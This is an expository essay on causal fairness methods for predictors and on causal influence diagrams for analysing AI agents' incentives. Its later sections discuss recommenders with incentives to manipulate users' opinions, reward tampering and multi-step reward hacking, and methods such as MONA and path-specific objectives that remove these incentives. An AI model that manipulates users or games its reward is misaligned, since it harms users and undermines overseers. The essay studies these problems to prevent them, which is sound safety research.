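The graph does help people see where they disagree. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) recommends causal models because they make explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. Someone who thinks Berkeley treated women unfairly has to say whether they are making a factual claim that gender directly affected admission or a judgment that the path through department is unfair.

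Silva's example of a business loan is harder than the Berkeley case. Local customers are prejudiced against the applicant's ethnic group, so the business is more likely to fail and the loan to go unpaid. The path from ethnicity through the customers to default is real, and a lender who ignores it will underestimate the risk. If the lender treats the path as fair, the applicant loses the loan because of other people's prejudice, but if the lender treats it as unfair, the applicant may get the loan and end up struggling with debt. Silva thinks much depends on who pays when the business fails, and suggests that public or charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks, could cover part of the loss. That would weaken the case for refusing the loan, even if the customers were as prejudiced as before.

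## Building a predictor without the unfair effect

Once a lender has decided which paths are unfair, it needs a predictor that ignores whatever travels along them. Researchers developed three ways of building one in 2017 and 2018: predicting only from things the sensitive attribute does not influence, limiting the unfair effect while fitting the model, and correcting each person's data before making the prediction. The linear model from the earlier sections, with its random terms restored, shows how much the results can differ:

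M = 2A + e_M

W = A + M + e_W

Y = 3A + M + 2W

As before, the direct path and every path through M are unfair, and A → W → Y is fair. Take an applicant with A = 1, M = 3 and W = 5. The last equation predicts 3 + 3 + 10 = 16, and the other two equations give e_M = 1 and e_W = 1.

### Predicting from hidden background variables

Kusner and colleagues build their predictor from the random terms. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives Y = 11A + 3e_M + 2e_W. Their predictor keeps 3e_M + 2e_W and replaces 11A with the same constant for everyone. The applicant gets 5 plus this constant, and so does anyone from the other group with the same random terms.

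Modellers can rarely recover the random terms exactly from real data, so the general procedure uses likely values. The modeller writes down a causal model with hidden variables and, for each person in the training data, draws several values of those variables that fit the person's record. The modeller then trains an ordinary learning algorithm on these draws, together with any observed variables that the attribute does not influence. For a new applicant, the modeller draws hidden values again and averages the resulting predictions. These draws require the applicant's race or sex, so a lender that isn't allowed to collect this information can't use the method.

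The modeller can make weaker or stronger assumptions. Using only observed variables that the attribute doesn't influence requires knowing which ones those are, but doesn't require any equations. Adding a hidden variable requires a theory of what it is and what it affects. In the strongest version, the modeller specifies every equation and can then calculate the random terms from the data.

Kusner and colleagues used the two stronger versions to predict first-year grades with data from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. One predictor, Fair K, assumes that a hidden variable called knowledge affects a student's entrance test, earlier grades and first-year grade. The other, Fair Add, predicts the entrance test and earlier grades from race and sex, and keeps only the differences between each student's actual and predicted results. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on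 the 20% of students held out of training.

| Predictor | Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | entrance test, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | entrance test, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | parts of the test and grades that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% larger than Full's, and Fair K's is about 6% larger. To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues simulated the same students with a different race or sex. Full's predictions changed with race but hardly with sex, because the fitted influence of sex on test scores and grades was weak. Unaware's predictions followed the same pattern, with smaller changes. But the simulation used the same causal model as Fair K, so it could not reveal mistakes in that model. Kusner and colleagues accept that no data, even from experiments on every variable,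 can fully confirm a causal model's equations.

This method suits cases where every path is unfair and the modeller has a defensible theory of the hidden causes. In the worked example it removes too much, because 2 of the 11 points it removes come from the fair path.

### Limiting the effect while fitting the model

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, start from the unfair effect itself. They imagine a "fair world" that resembles the actual one as closely as possible, except that the effect along the unfair paths is close to zero. To approximate it, they choose the model parameters α that solve

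maximise L(D; α) subject to ε_l ≤ g(D) ≤ ε_u

where L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data D, g is an estimate of the unfair effect, and the two ε's are the smallest and largest effects one will tolerate. If the direct path is the only unfair one and the outcome model is a linear regression, the unfair effect is just the coefficient on the attribute. Requiring it to be zero is then the same as dropping the attribute from the regression. When unfair paths run through other variables, the constraint involves products of coefficients from several equations.

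The effect has to be identifiable, which means the modeller can compute it from the available data, given the graph and stated assumptions. The modeller can choose bounds that increase an effect as well as bounds that reduce it. Nabi and Shpitser suggest representing affirmative action this way, with a minimum effect along paths such as those through academic merit.

Predictions for new applicants are harder, because their data come from the actual world and already contain the unfair influence. Nabi and Shpitser therefore use only the variables whose distribution the fitting left unchanged, and average over the others. In the worked example, M and W both contain unfair influence, so averaging over them leaves only A to predict from. Every applicant with A = 1 gets the same prediction, however different their records. Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of this kind unavoidable, since the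 discrimination came from using all the information as effectively as possible.

Nabi and Shpitser tested the method on data about COMPAS, Northpointe's tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The data cover more than 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014. They restricted the analysis to Black and white defendants, and treated the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct path as unfair. In their unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%. The constraint limits only the average effect, so a model can satisfy it even if it affects individual defendants in ways that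 cancel out.

Nabi and Shpitser also estimated a direct effect of 2.1 for Northpointe's own scores, although Northpointe does not use race as an input. This is possible because "direct" only means that the influence doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph. It could still pass through information Northpointe had about defendants that the graph leaves out. Nabi and Shpitser had neither the proprietary model nor all its inputs, and they call the result their best guess.

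Their other dataset, Adult, contains census records for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They counted the direct effect of gender and its effect through marital status as unfair. Together these effects multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Holding this odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Chiappa and Gillam report that a dummy classifier, which learns nothing from the inputs, reaches about 74% on the same task, so the fair model was of little use as a predictor.

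A constraint can also appear to succeed when it has failed. Nabi and Shpitser simulated data on 4,000 people in which the true direct effect was about 3, then fitted an outcome equation of the wrong form. The constrained effect lay between −0.5 and 0.5 when estimated with that equation, but an estimator that did not depend on it gave 3.07, so the constraint had not removed the effect. Nabi and Shpitser recommend estimators that remain reliable when the outcome equation is wrong, provided the equations for the other variables are right.

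Limiting the effect makes most sense when a regulator or court has set a tolerance for it, because the modeller can report the estimated effect alongside the accuracy. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) continues this approach by constraining the average effect along a chosen set of unfair paths. The method is a poor choice when most of the useful information about people is in variables that the unfair paths affect.

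### Correcting each person's data

Chiappa and Gillam keep those variables but change their values. For the applicant above, they would keep e_M = 1 and e_W = 1 and set A to its reference value of 0 along the unfair arrows only. M becomes 0 + 1 = 1. W becomes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, because A still has its actual value along the fair arrow to W. The prediction is then 0 + 1 + 6 = 7. This is 9 less than the original 16, which matches the unfair effect the previous section found for this model. The corrected prediction still reflects the applicant's own random terms and the 2 points from the fair path.

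In a linear model, one could subtract the unfair effect from the prediction. The variable-by-variable correction also works in nonlinear models, where calculating that effect may be impractical. Chiappa and Gillam add a hidden variable for each variable that needs correcting, use a neural network to infer the hidden variable's likely values, and rerun the model with the reference value along the unfair arrows.

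The inferred hidden variables can contain information about the sensitive attribute. If sex and age jointly affect marital status in a way the equations leave out, the hidden variable absorbs that effect, and its distribution then differs between men and women. Chiappa and Gillam demonstrate this in a simulation and point out that Kusner and colleagues' method has the same weakness. They penalize the model during training when the hidden variables have different distributions in the two groups. The penalty helps against one kind of error, but equal distributions don't prove that the model is right about any individual.

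They first tested their method on admissions records for 4,526 Berkeley applicants, altered to add direct discrimination against women. A predictor that used both sex and department was 71.6% accurate at reproducing the altered decisions, and one that used only the influence of department was 67.9% accurate. Their method's accuracy was 67.1%, close to that of the department-only predictor, which was the intended result. On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, the method removed the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, checking account and housing. Accuracy was 76% with or without the correction, although the test set had only 300 people.

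The Adult results depended on how long training lasted. After 5,000 steps, before the penalty applied, the corrected predictions were 81.7% accurate, but the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between the sexes. After 8,000 steps, most of that difference was gone and accuracy was 80.2%. Accuracy was 79.4% after 15,000 steps and fell to 74.0%, the level of the dummy classifier, after 20,000. The results at 8,000 and 15,000 steps look much better than the 72% from limiting the effect. But Nabi and Shpitser measured the remaining unfair effect, whereas Chiappa and Gillam measured how much the hidden variables depended on sex, so the two models may not be equally fair.

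Correction is the best of these methods when some paths are fair, personal differences matter, and there is enough data to model every variable that needs changing. The developer should still estimate the remaining effect separately, since correction doesn't require calculating it.

### Could everyone prefer an unfair policy?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that a fairness constraint can harm the people it is supposed to protect, as well as reduce accuracy. They consider a college with a limited number of places. The interested parties all want students who will graduate, but they differ in how much, if at all, they value admitting members of an underrepresented racial group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they would all prefer another policy within the same limit on places.

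Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, are almost always strongly dominated. They assume that the parties agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and rank applicants within each group in the same order. They also assume that the value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so that large numbers of applicants don't tie. Finally, the fairness criterion must compare applicants within a finite number of categories, at least two of which contain members of every group. Under these assumptions, the result can fail only for distributions of applicants that would require a mathematical coincidence.

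This is because any undominated policy must admit the applicants above some cut-off in each group. Fairness towards one category of applicants determines how the groups' cut-offs relate to each other, and the number of places then determines their values. Fairness towards a second category adds a condition that these cut-offs will meet only by chance.

A stronger result applies when the criterion compares people who share all their observed data, as counterfactual fairness does. In the simulated example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores both directly and through academic preparation. The college sees only race and test scores. It accepts the influence of race through preparation but wants to remove the influence that goes directly from opportunities to scores, for example through access to test coaching. Among 100,000 simulated applicants, the best policy satisfying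 this requirement was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission. Another policy would have admitted more students from the underrepresented group and produced more graduates.

Fairness leads to a lottery because it gives every applicant the same chance of admission. The applicants with the highest chance might have had any of the scores in the other group if their race had been different along the unfair path. Fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance attached to those scores. None of those chances can exceed the highest, so the average can equal it only if they all do. Everyone in the other group therefore has the highest chance, and the same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group does too.

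The lottery result fails if changing race would move every applicant's score by the same amount. Cut-offs that differ by this amount are then fair. Fair Add from the law school experiment makes this assumption, because its equations add a fixed quantity for race. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely in practice, and I agree. To avoid the lottery this way, defenders must make a strong assumption about individuals that no data can confirm. They can instead require fairness on average, as Nabi and Shpitser do, which avoids the lottery but usually leaves the policy dominated.

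Defenders have better answers to the general result. The theorem assumes that the parties care about who gets in and who graduates, but not about how the college reaches its decisions. That excludes anyone who thinks it wrong to reject a student because of a biased test, even if the alternative produces fewer graduates. The policies that these parties all prefer also generally treat the same score differently depending on race. Many people would object to that whatever the results, and in some settings it would be illegal. The theorem also shows only that a better policy exists, not how much better it is.

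Kusner and colleagues also argue that the outcome being predicted may itself reflect prejudice. If prejudice makes members of one group more likely to default, as in the business loan example, an accurate prediction of default will reproduce the effects of that prejudice, so fairness requires some loss of accuracy. This defence answers the complaint about accuracy better than it answers Nilforoshan and colleagues, because a college that cares about its students still has reason to care whether they will graduate, even if the obstacles they face are unjust.

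Nilforoshan and colleagues would have the college state how much it values graduation and diversity and choose the policy with the best expected results. That makes the trade-off explicit, but the college still has to estimate the effects of its decisions and get people to agree on those values.

### The cost of each path

The theorem treats a fairness requirement as a whole, but a decision-maker may want to know how much accuracy is lost by removing each path. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) measure this by training predictors with different effects removed and calculating the resulting increase in prediction error. They consider direct, indirect and spurious effects. Spurious effects are associations that arise because the attribute and the outcome are both related to something else, such as age.

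The increase in error from removing an effect depends on which others the modeller has already removed. Three effects can be removed in six orders, so Plečko and Bareinboim average over all six. For each effect, they then calculate how much the gap between the groups' average predictions shrinks per unit of added error.

Their training method updates Nabi and Shpitser's. It adds a penalty for violating the constraints and searches for the smallest penalty at which the constraints hold on data not used for training. It also requires the effects along fair paths to stay as large as they are in the real outcomes. Otherwise a model could remove gender's direct effect but exaggerate gender's effect through education.

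Plečko and Bareinboim tested this on 2018 US census data, imagining a government that sets new employees' salaries by predicting them from data on existing employees. Removing the indirect effect of gender, through family status, education and work, increased the error most. Removing the direct effect increased it less and gave the best ratio of equality gained to accuracy lost. This helps employers, since the direct effect is usually also the hardest to defend. The lost accuracy could matter in court too. US employment law may permit a practice that disadvantages one group if it serves a business necessity, and Plečko and Bareinboim note that some European Court of Justice rulings have taken lost accuracy into account.

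Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, contrary to studies that found a negligible loss of accuracy. Many of those studies required equal error rates across groups, which a perfect predictor satisfies. But the loss also depends on how one removes an effect. In the car insurer's predictor, X − A, the direct effect of race cancels its indirect effect through the colour of the car. Plečko and Bareinboim require each effect to be zero separately. A linear predictor that meets this requirement has to ignore the car's colour, and so loses the information colour gives about aggressive driving. Part of the loss they attribute to the indirect path therefore comes from not using race to correct for its effect on colour.

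Later work on COMPAS shows that removing the direct effect may also fail to make the scores fair. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports racial bias in the scores through a spurious path, which might explain why the tool's errors favoured white defendants. The three procedures from 2017 and 2018 remove effects of race, but this does not by itself remove a spurious association. The 2025 paper also found no direct path from sex to the score. Other researchers had argued that COMPAS overestimates women's risk because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. If they are right, adding a direct effect of sex could make the scores fairer, and a rule that always removed this effect would preserve the error.

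## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal influence diagram

The methods of 2017 and 2018 remove an unfair effect that a predictor would otherwise learn from its data. A designer can sometimes work out before training whether such an effect will arise, because that depends largely on what the system observes and what its training rewards. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives graphical tests for this. One test identifies the variables that the best possible decisions may have to depend on, which matters for a lender or a university. Another identifies the variables a system may gain from influencing, which matters for a recommender.

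### Drawing the diagram

In a causal influence diagram, researchers usually draw the agent's decisions as rectangles, the utilities it maximises as diamonds and all other variables as circles. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, meaning the agent observes that variable before deciding. Every other arrow has its usual causal meaning, and no arrows leave a utility. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make better decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a trained system will do.

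Their first example is a university that predicts applicants' grades in order to decide whom to admit. The predictor observes each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is its accuracy. In this invented cohort, race influences which high school people attend, the school influences their education, and gender has no effect on grades. The diagram has these arrows:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
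- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

Calculations also require an equation for every variable except the decision. The agent's policy, a rule that turns observations into a decision, supplies the missing equation. With a policy in place, the diagram and its equations form an ordinary structural causal model, and counterfactuals can be calculated as before. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. The main results cover diagrams with one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for a longer task. Researchers still use these diagrams; for example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies them to the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

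### When the best decision depends on a trait

A policy responds to a variable if intervening on that variable would change the decision for some values of the random terms. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Such an incentive can be good or bad. Designers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, but a university does not want its predictor to respond to race.

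The graphical test for a response incentive first removes the information links from observations that cannot help the agent, then checks for a directed path from the variable to the decision in the remaining diagram. If there is no such path, the variable has no response incentive, whatever equations relate the variables.

An observation cannot help if it carries no further information about the utility once the agent's other observations and its decision are known. This is the case if every route between the observation and the utility is blocked, where a route can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable blocks a route that passes through it, unless both neighbouring arrows on the route point into it. A variable with both arrows pointing into it blocks the route only if neither it nor anything it influences is known.

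Two routes lead from gender to accuracy. One goes through the predicted grade, which is known, so it is blocked. The other goes from gender to the predicted grade, back to high school, and on through education and grade. This route is open at the predicted grade because two arrows meet there, but it is blocked at high school, which the predictor observes. The link from gender to the predicted grade is therefore removed. The link from high school to the predicted grade stays because the route from high school to accuracy through education and grade has no observed variables in between. The path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains, so race can have a response incentive but gender cannot.

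Suppose that half the students at one school get a grade of 68 and half get 72, while at another school half get 58 and half get 62. A predictor that minimises squared error predicts 70 for the first school and 60 for the second. If an applicant from the second school would have attended the first had their race been different, their prediction would have been 70 instead of 60. Any predictor that closes this gap has a larger squared error.

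Everitt and colleagues connect this with fairness research by proving a theorem that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. Kusner and colleagues had shown only when unfairness is possible, which requires a directed path from the attribute to the decision. Race and gender both have such a path here, but the theorem shows that only for race can the pursuit of accuracy force the predictor to be unfair. The theorem applies to every predictor trained on this task with these inputs, so the university doesn't have to audit each one to discover the problem.

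Because a response incentive requires all optimal policies to respond to gender, its absence guarantees only that some optimal policy is fair, and training may produce a different one. Suppose the university counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the grade exactly. At the first school, a predictor could then give 72 to every man and 68 to every woman and be right half the time, as often as the best rule that ignores gender. This predictor is optimal but plainly unfair. Removing gender from the inputs eliminates that risk without reducing accuracy here.

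For race, Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding the high school from the predictor. This removes the incentive but leaves the predictor with no useful information, so it can do no better than give everyone the same prediction. Someone who considers the path through school fair would see no reason to accept this loss of accuracy. The response incentive, like counterfactual fairness, does not distinguish between fair and unfair paths.

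It also doesn't show whether adding an applicant's race as an input would make the predictor more accurate. When the applicant's high school is an input, adding race doesn't improve accuracy, even though the best predictions depend on race. When the school is hidden, race would improve the predictions, but they can't depend on it. A new input that correlates with race would then bring the unfairness back.

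Carey and colleagues discuss a proposal to worry about an attribute only when it has a response incentive and the predictor would also gain from observing it. In their example, an insurer predicts car accidents from marital status and address. Race influences where people live, and address influences how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen. Since the insurer knows the address, learning a driver's race would not help it, so under the combined test there is no incentive to be unfair. This is hard to accept, since the way accidents are recorded would make drivers from some neighbourhoods pay more, much as heavier policing distorts the arrest figures in Kusner and colleagues' example.

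Another approach is to compare the predictions with the training labels, the outcomes from which the predictor learns. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst and colleagues (2022) call unfairness "introduced" if the disparity between groups is larger in the predictions than in the labels. For example, the insurer that sees only a car's colour introduces unfairness because colour is related to race, so its average predictions differ between groups with the same accident rate. Ashurst and colleagues also define a path-specific version, which subtracts the effect on the labels along chosen paths from the effect on the predictions along the same paths. This can reveal that a predictor strengthens an unfair influence, but a predictor that faithfully reproduces biased arrest records introduces no unfairness under either definition.

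### When influence pays

The value of control is the utility an agent could gain if it were free to set a variable as it liked. Carey and colleagues use the example of a chess program to show why this older concept overstates what an agent will try to do. The program would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once, even if it has no way to make that happen. Predicting an agent's behaviour also requires knowing whether its decision can influence the variable.

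The instrumental control incentive combines the two conditions. Let π* be an optimal policy, o the agent's observations, U its utility and X the variable in question. X(d) is the value that X would have if the agent made some alternative decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some observations o that can occur and some alternative d. Both expectations assume that the agent follows π*. On the left, though, X takes the value that d would have given it, while everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. The difference between the two sides is Pearl's natural indirect effect, with the optimal decision as the reference value.

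Consider a recommender that can show a user neutral or provocative posts. The numbers are invented:

- Neutral posts earn a click with probability 0.5 and leave the user's opinion unchanged.
- Provocative posts earn a click with probability 0.8, because they change the user's opinion.
- If the opinion somehow stayed as it was, provocative posts would earn a click with probability only 0.4.

The optimal policy is to show provocative posts. To check for an incentive on the user's opinion, we take neutral posts as the alternative d. The left side of the formula describes a user who sees provocative posts but keeps the opinion they would have had after neutral ones, so it equals 0.4. The right side equals 0.8, so the two sides differ and the incentive exists.

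Switching from neutral to provocative posts raises the click probability by 0.3 in total. The natural direct effect is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, because provocative posts do slightly worse when opinion stays the same. The change of opinion adds 0.4, which makes them the better choice. A company that looked only at total clicks would see an improvement but could not tell that all of it came from changing its users.

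The graphical test does not use these numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. Here such a path runs from posts through opinion to clicks. Clicks are also on a path, which is appropriate because the recommender's job is to earn them. The user's earlier opinions are not, because the decision cannot change them, even though controlling them would be valuable.

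The path through opinion has two parts. Carey and colleagues point out that a designer can do little about the first, since posts will influence opinions. The second part, from opinions to the reward, depends on how the designer defines the reward, and the idea behind path-specific objectives is to cut the path there.

The same test can compare training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the results of its actions, including results many steps later. *MONA* (2025) proposes to train each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, to prevent multi-step plans that collect reward in unwanted ways. In a diagram of ordinary training, paths run from an action through every later state to later rewards, so the agent can have an incentive to control all of those states. In the diagram for MONA, the paths from an action to its rewards pass only through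 the next state, so the agent can have an incentive to control that state but not any later one.

### Intent and side effects

An incentive to influence something differs from an intention to influence it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

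Ward and colleagues assess intent using the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. In an example they take from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis causes the death he had planned, but he did not intend to cause it this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. An instrumental control incentive, in contrast, depends on what the agent can actually influence and gain.

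*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) examines whether a system that has learned which actions earn rewards, but has no model of how those actions work, can have the beliefs that intent usually requires. It suggests that rewarded habits come close, but concedes that calling them beliefs may stretch the word. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition and describes it as behavioural rather than mentalistic, which largely avoids the question of whether a system has beliefs.

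Under Ward and colleagues' definition, whether the recommender intends to change the user's opinion depends on how well neutral posts would do if the opinion were going to change anyway. The three numbers above don't include this, so we can't tell from them whether the recommender has this kind of intent. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls it additive intent and defines a counterpart, subtractive intent, which is present if the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative once it lost its influence on the variable. Without a change of opinion, provocative posts would earn 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 from neutral posts, so the recommender has subtractive intent to change the user's opinion.

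The two versions can give different results. Suppose neutral posts would earn 0.7 if the opinion changed anyway. Provocative posts would still be better, at 0.8, so the recommender would have no additive intent to change the opinion. But it would not have chosen provocative posts if they left opinions alone, so it would have subtractive intent. For a designer worried about manipulation, subtractive intent seems more useful here because it identifies the cases in which removing the influence would change what the recommender does.

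Agents can also change things without benefiting from the change. Carey defines an impact incentive by comparing an optimal policy with a baseline policy, such as always showing neutral posts. A variable has an impact incentive if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from its value under the baseline. The graphical test is wider because it requires the decision to influence both the variable and a utility, but does not require the variable to lie on a path to that utility. Alice's car passes this test even though Bob gains nothing from destroying it.

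The recommender example can illustrate all of these concepts if we vary only what provocative posts would earn if the user's opinion stayed the same. In every row below, neutral posts earn 0.5, while provocative posts earn 0.8 and change the user's opinion.

| Provocative posts, opinion unchanged | Instrumental control incentive on opinion | Subtractive intent to change opinion | Impact incentive on opinion |
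|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.8 | no | no | yes |

In the second row, the recommender gains 0.2 by changing the user's opinion, but it would choose provocative posts even without that gain. In the last row, it gains nothing from the change, which is only a side effect. The user's opinion changes in the same way in every row, but removing the incentive protects users only in the first row.

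One might try to prevent side effects by penalising the recommender when a user's opinion moves away from the baseline. Carey notes that opinion would then affect the agent's utility through the penalty, so the agent would have an instrumental control incentive on opinion and would try to keep it near the baseline. That could be welcome if other people are pushing users towards extremism, but the recommender would also resist changes of mind that it did not cause.

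### What a path does not settle

All three rows of the table have the same diagram, but the last has no instrumental control incentive even though the path exists. A path shows only that some set of equations would produce the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that such equations exist for every diagram with this kind of path, so no test using the graph alone could do better. According to Carey, it is an open question how often a path comes with a real incentive. The graph also does not show the size of an incentive, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether changing opinions earns the recommender 0.4 or 0.004.

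The absence of a path is much more informative. If no path runs from the decision through a variable to a utility, no policy, optimal or not, can affect that utility through that variable. Finding no instrumental control incentive gives a weaker guarantee. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user watches any video that matches their taste or is addictive. Matching the user's taste and showing addictive videos are both optimal policies, since either keeps the user watching. Suppose we add addiction to the model as a separate variable. An instrumental control incentive would require every optimal policy to benefit from addiction, and a recommender that matches the user's taste doesn't, so there is no such incentive. Training could still produce the recommender that addicts its users. To rule this out, a designer needs a diagram with no path from the decision through addiction to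 the utility.

Such a guarantee depends on the diagram being accurate, and different diagrams can fit the same data while implying different incentives. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers know some of the arrows, because they choose what the agent observes and how its reward is calculated. But even a designer who knows every mechanism has to decide what to label as the utility. Carey illustrates this with a Q-learner, which estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility is the reward, a path runs from the action through the next state of the environment to the reward, so the agent can have an incentive to control that state. If the utility is the estimate, the action affects it directly and the next state is a side effect. The system behaves identically under either label, and its influence on the next state is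 just as finely tuned to its reward.

In MONA, the overseer may approve an action because of what they expect it to lead to. The diagram still has no path through later states, but training favours actions with the long-term results that the overseer predicts and likes. The protection therefore comes from the overseer's judgement as well as from the missing path.

Related variables cause a similar problem. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another acts as a proxy for it. A recommender with no incentive to change its users' opinions may still have an incentive to make them angry, and the posts that make them angry may also change their opinions.

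When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at another. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens with 9 and 9. An agent that sets the first digit to 9 has an incentive to control the second, but if it sets the first to 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is. The graphical tests can still rule out an incentive at a given decision if the other decisions are treated as ordinary variables. If there is no relevant path, the incentive is absent at that decision, whatever the agent does at the others.

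Finally, the definitions assume an optimal policy, which a trained agent may not have. Carey and colleagues describe this as assuming the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. The assumption can fail, as it did in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Ward and colleagues discuss experiments by other researchers in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. A diagram with collecting the coin as the utility would correctly describe what the training rewarded, but not what the agent had learned to do.

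Ward and colleagues therefore propose testing the agent itself by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests that it was trying to get the coin.

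The method is harder to apply to language models, because guaranteeing an outcome usually means telling the model about it. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. To learn an agent's reasons from its behaviour, an experimenter has to change one outcome without changing anything else the agent responds to, which is rarely possible by adding a sentence to a prompt.

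## Training an agent to ignore gains made through a protected variable

In the recommender example, provocative posts earned more clicks than neutral ones only because they changed the user's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues propose training the agent on a score that excludes this gain. The designer chooses the variable to protect, works out how it would have developed if the agent had done something harmless, and scores every action as if the variable had developed that way. Provocative posts then score 0.4 and neutral posts 0.5, so the recommender shows neutral posts.

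### Robust and delicate parts of the world

The method assumes that at each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. Farquhar and colleagues split the state into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. S contains whatever the designer can write a suitable reward for and is content to let the agent influence, such as the bandwidth that recommended videos use. Z is subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning easy to harm by deliberate influence.

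A designer may struggle to write a reward for Z because nobody can defend a ranking of its values, as with users' political views. Even if a good ranking exists, the designer may not be able to describe it. If Z is the program that computes the reward, the designer can write a rule against altering it, but an altered program may no longer enforce the rule. If Z is the price of an asset, rewarding the agent for moving it may amount to illegal market manipulation. Sometimes the designer wants a division of roles, much as a society may ask judges to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

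Leaving Z out of the reward formula does not solve the problem. The recommender was rewarded only for clicks, but it still gained by changing opinions.

Removing the incentive to influence Z makes the agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that side effects not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes people type a phrase before deleting their files prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop anyone who wants the files gone.

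Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. This offers limited reassurance about a recommender, which repeats whatever earns clicks, unlike someone fumbling with a puzzle box at random. They describe a user whose existing beliefs make radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender would show that content for the clicks alone, without any incentive to change the user's beliefs. A single case like this proves that a state is unstable. Proving stability is much harder, because any manipulable state is unstable under some possible behaviour, so the designer has to find out how the agent is likely to behave in practice.

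### Cutting the arrows into Z

In the causal graph for this environment, the action and both parts of the state influence both parts of the next state. To score an action, the designer copies the graph and deletes every arrow into Z from an action or from S, at the current step and all later ones. If the designer deleted only the arrows from actions, an action could still affect Z indirectly by changing S at one step, which could change Z at the next. The arrows out of Z stay, so opinions still affect clicks. The deletions apply only to the model that produces the score, so posts still influence opinions in the world.

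Z now gets its value from a default action, ā, instead. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* (2023) by imagining an agent with two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through a chosen variable, here Z, and the other influences it in every other way. A path-specific objective always sets the first copy to ā and sets the second to the action under consideration, a.

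Write U for the total reward, and let π be the policy that the agent expects to follow at later steps. Farquhar and colleagues define the path-specific objective for a as the path-specific effect on U of taking a instead of ā, with influence passing only along the arrows left in the copied graph. For given values of the random terms, this is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā)

where later actions follow π. U(ā) is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so dropping it does not change which action is best. The designer can therefore calculate the reward as usual, but with the Z that the default action would have produced. This is Pearl's natural direct effect, with Z as the intermediate variable and the default action as the reference.

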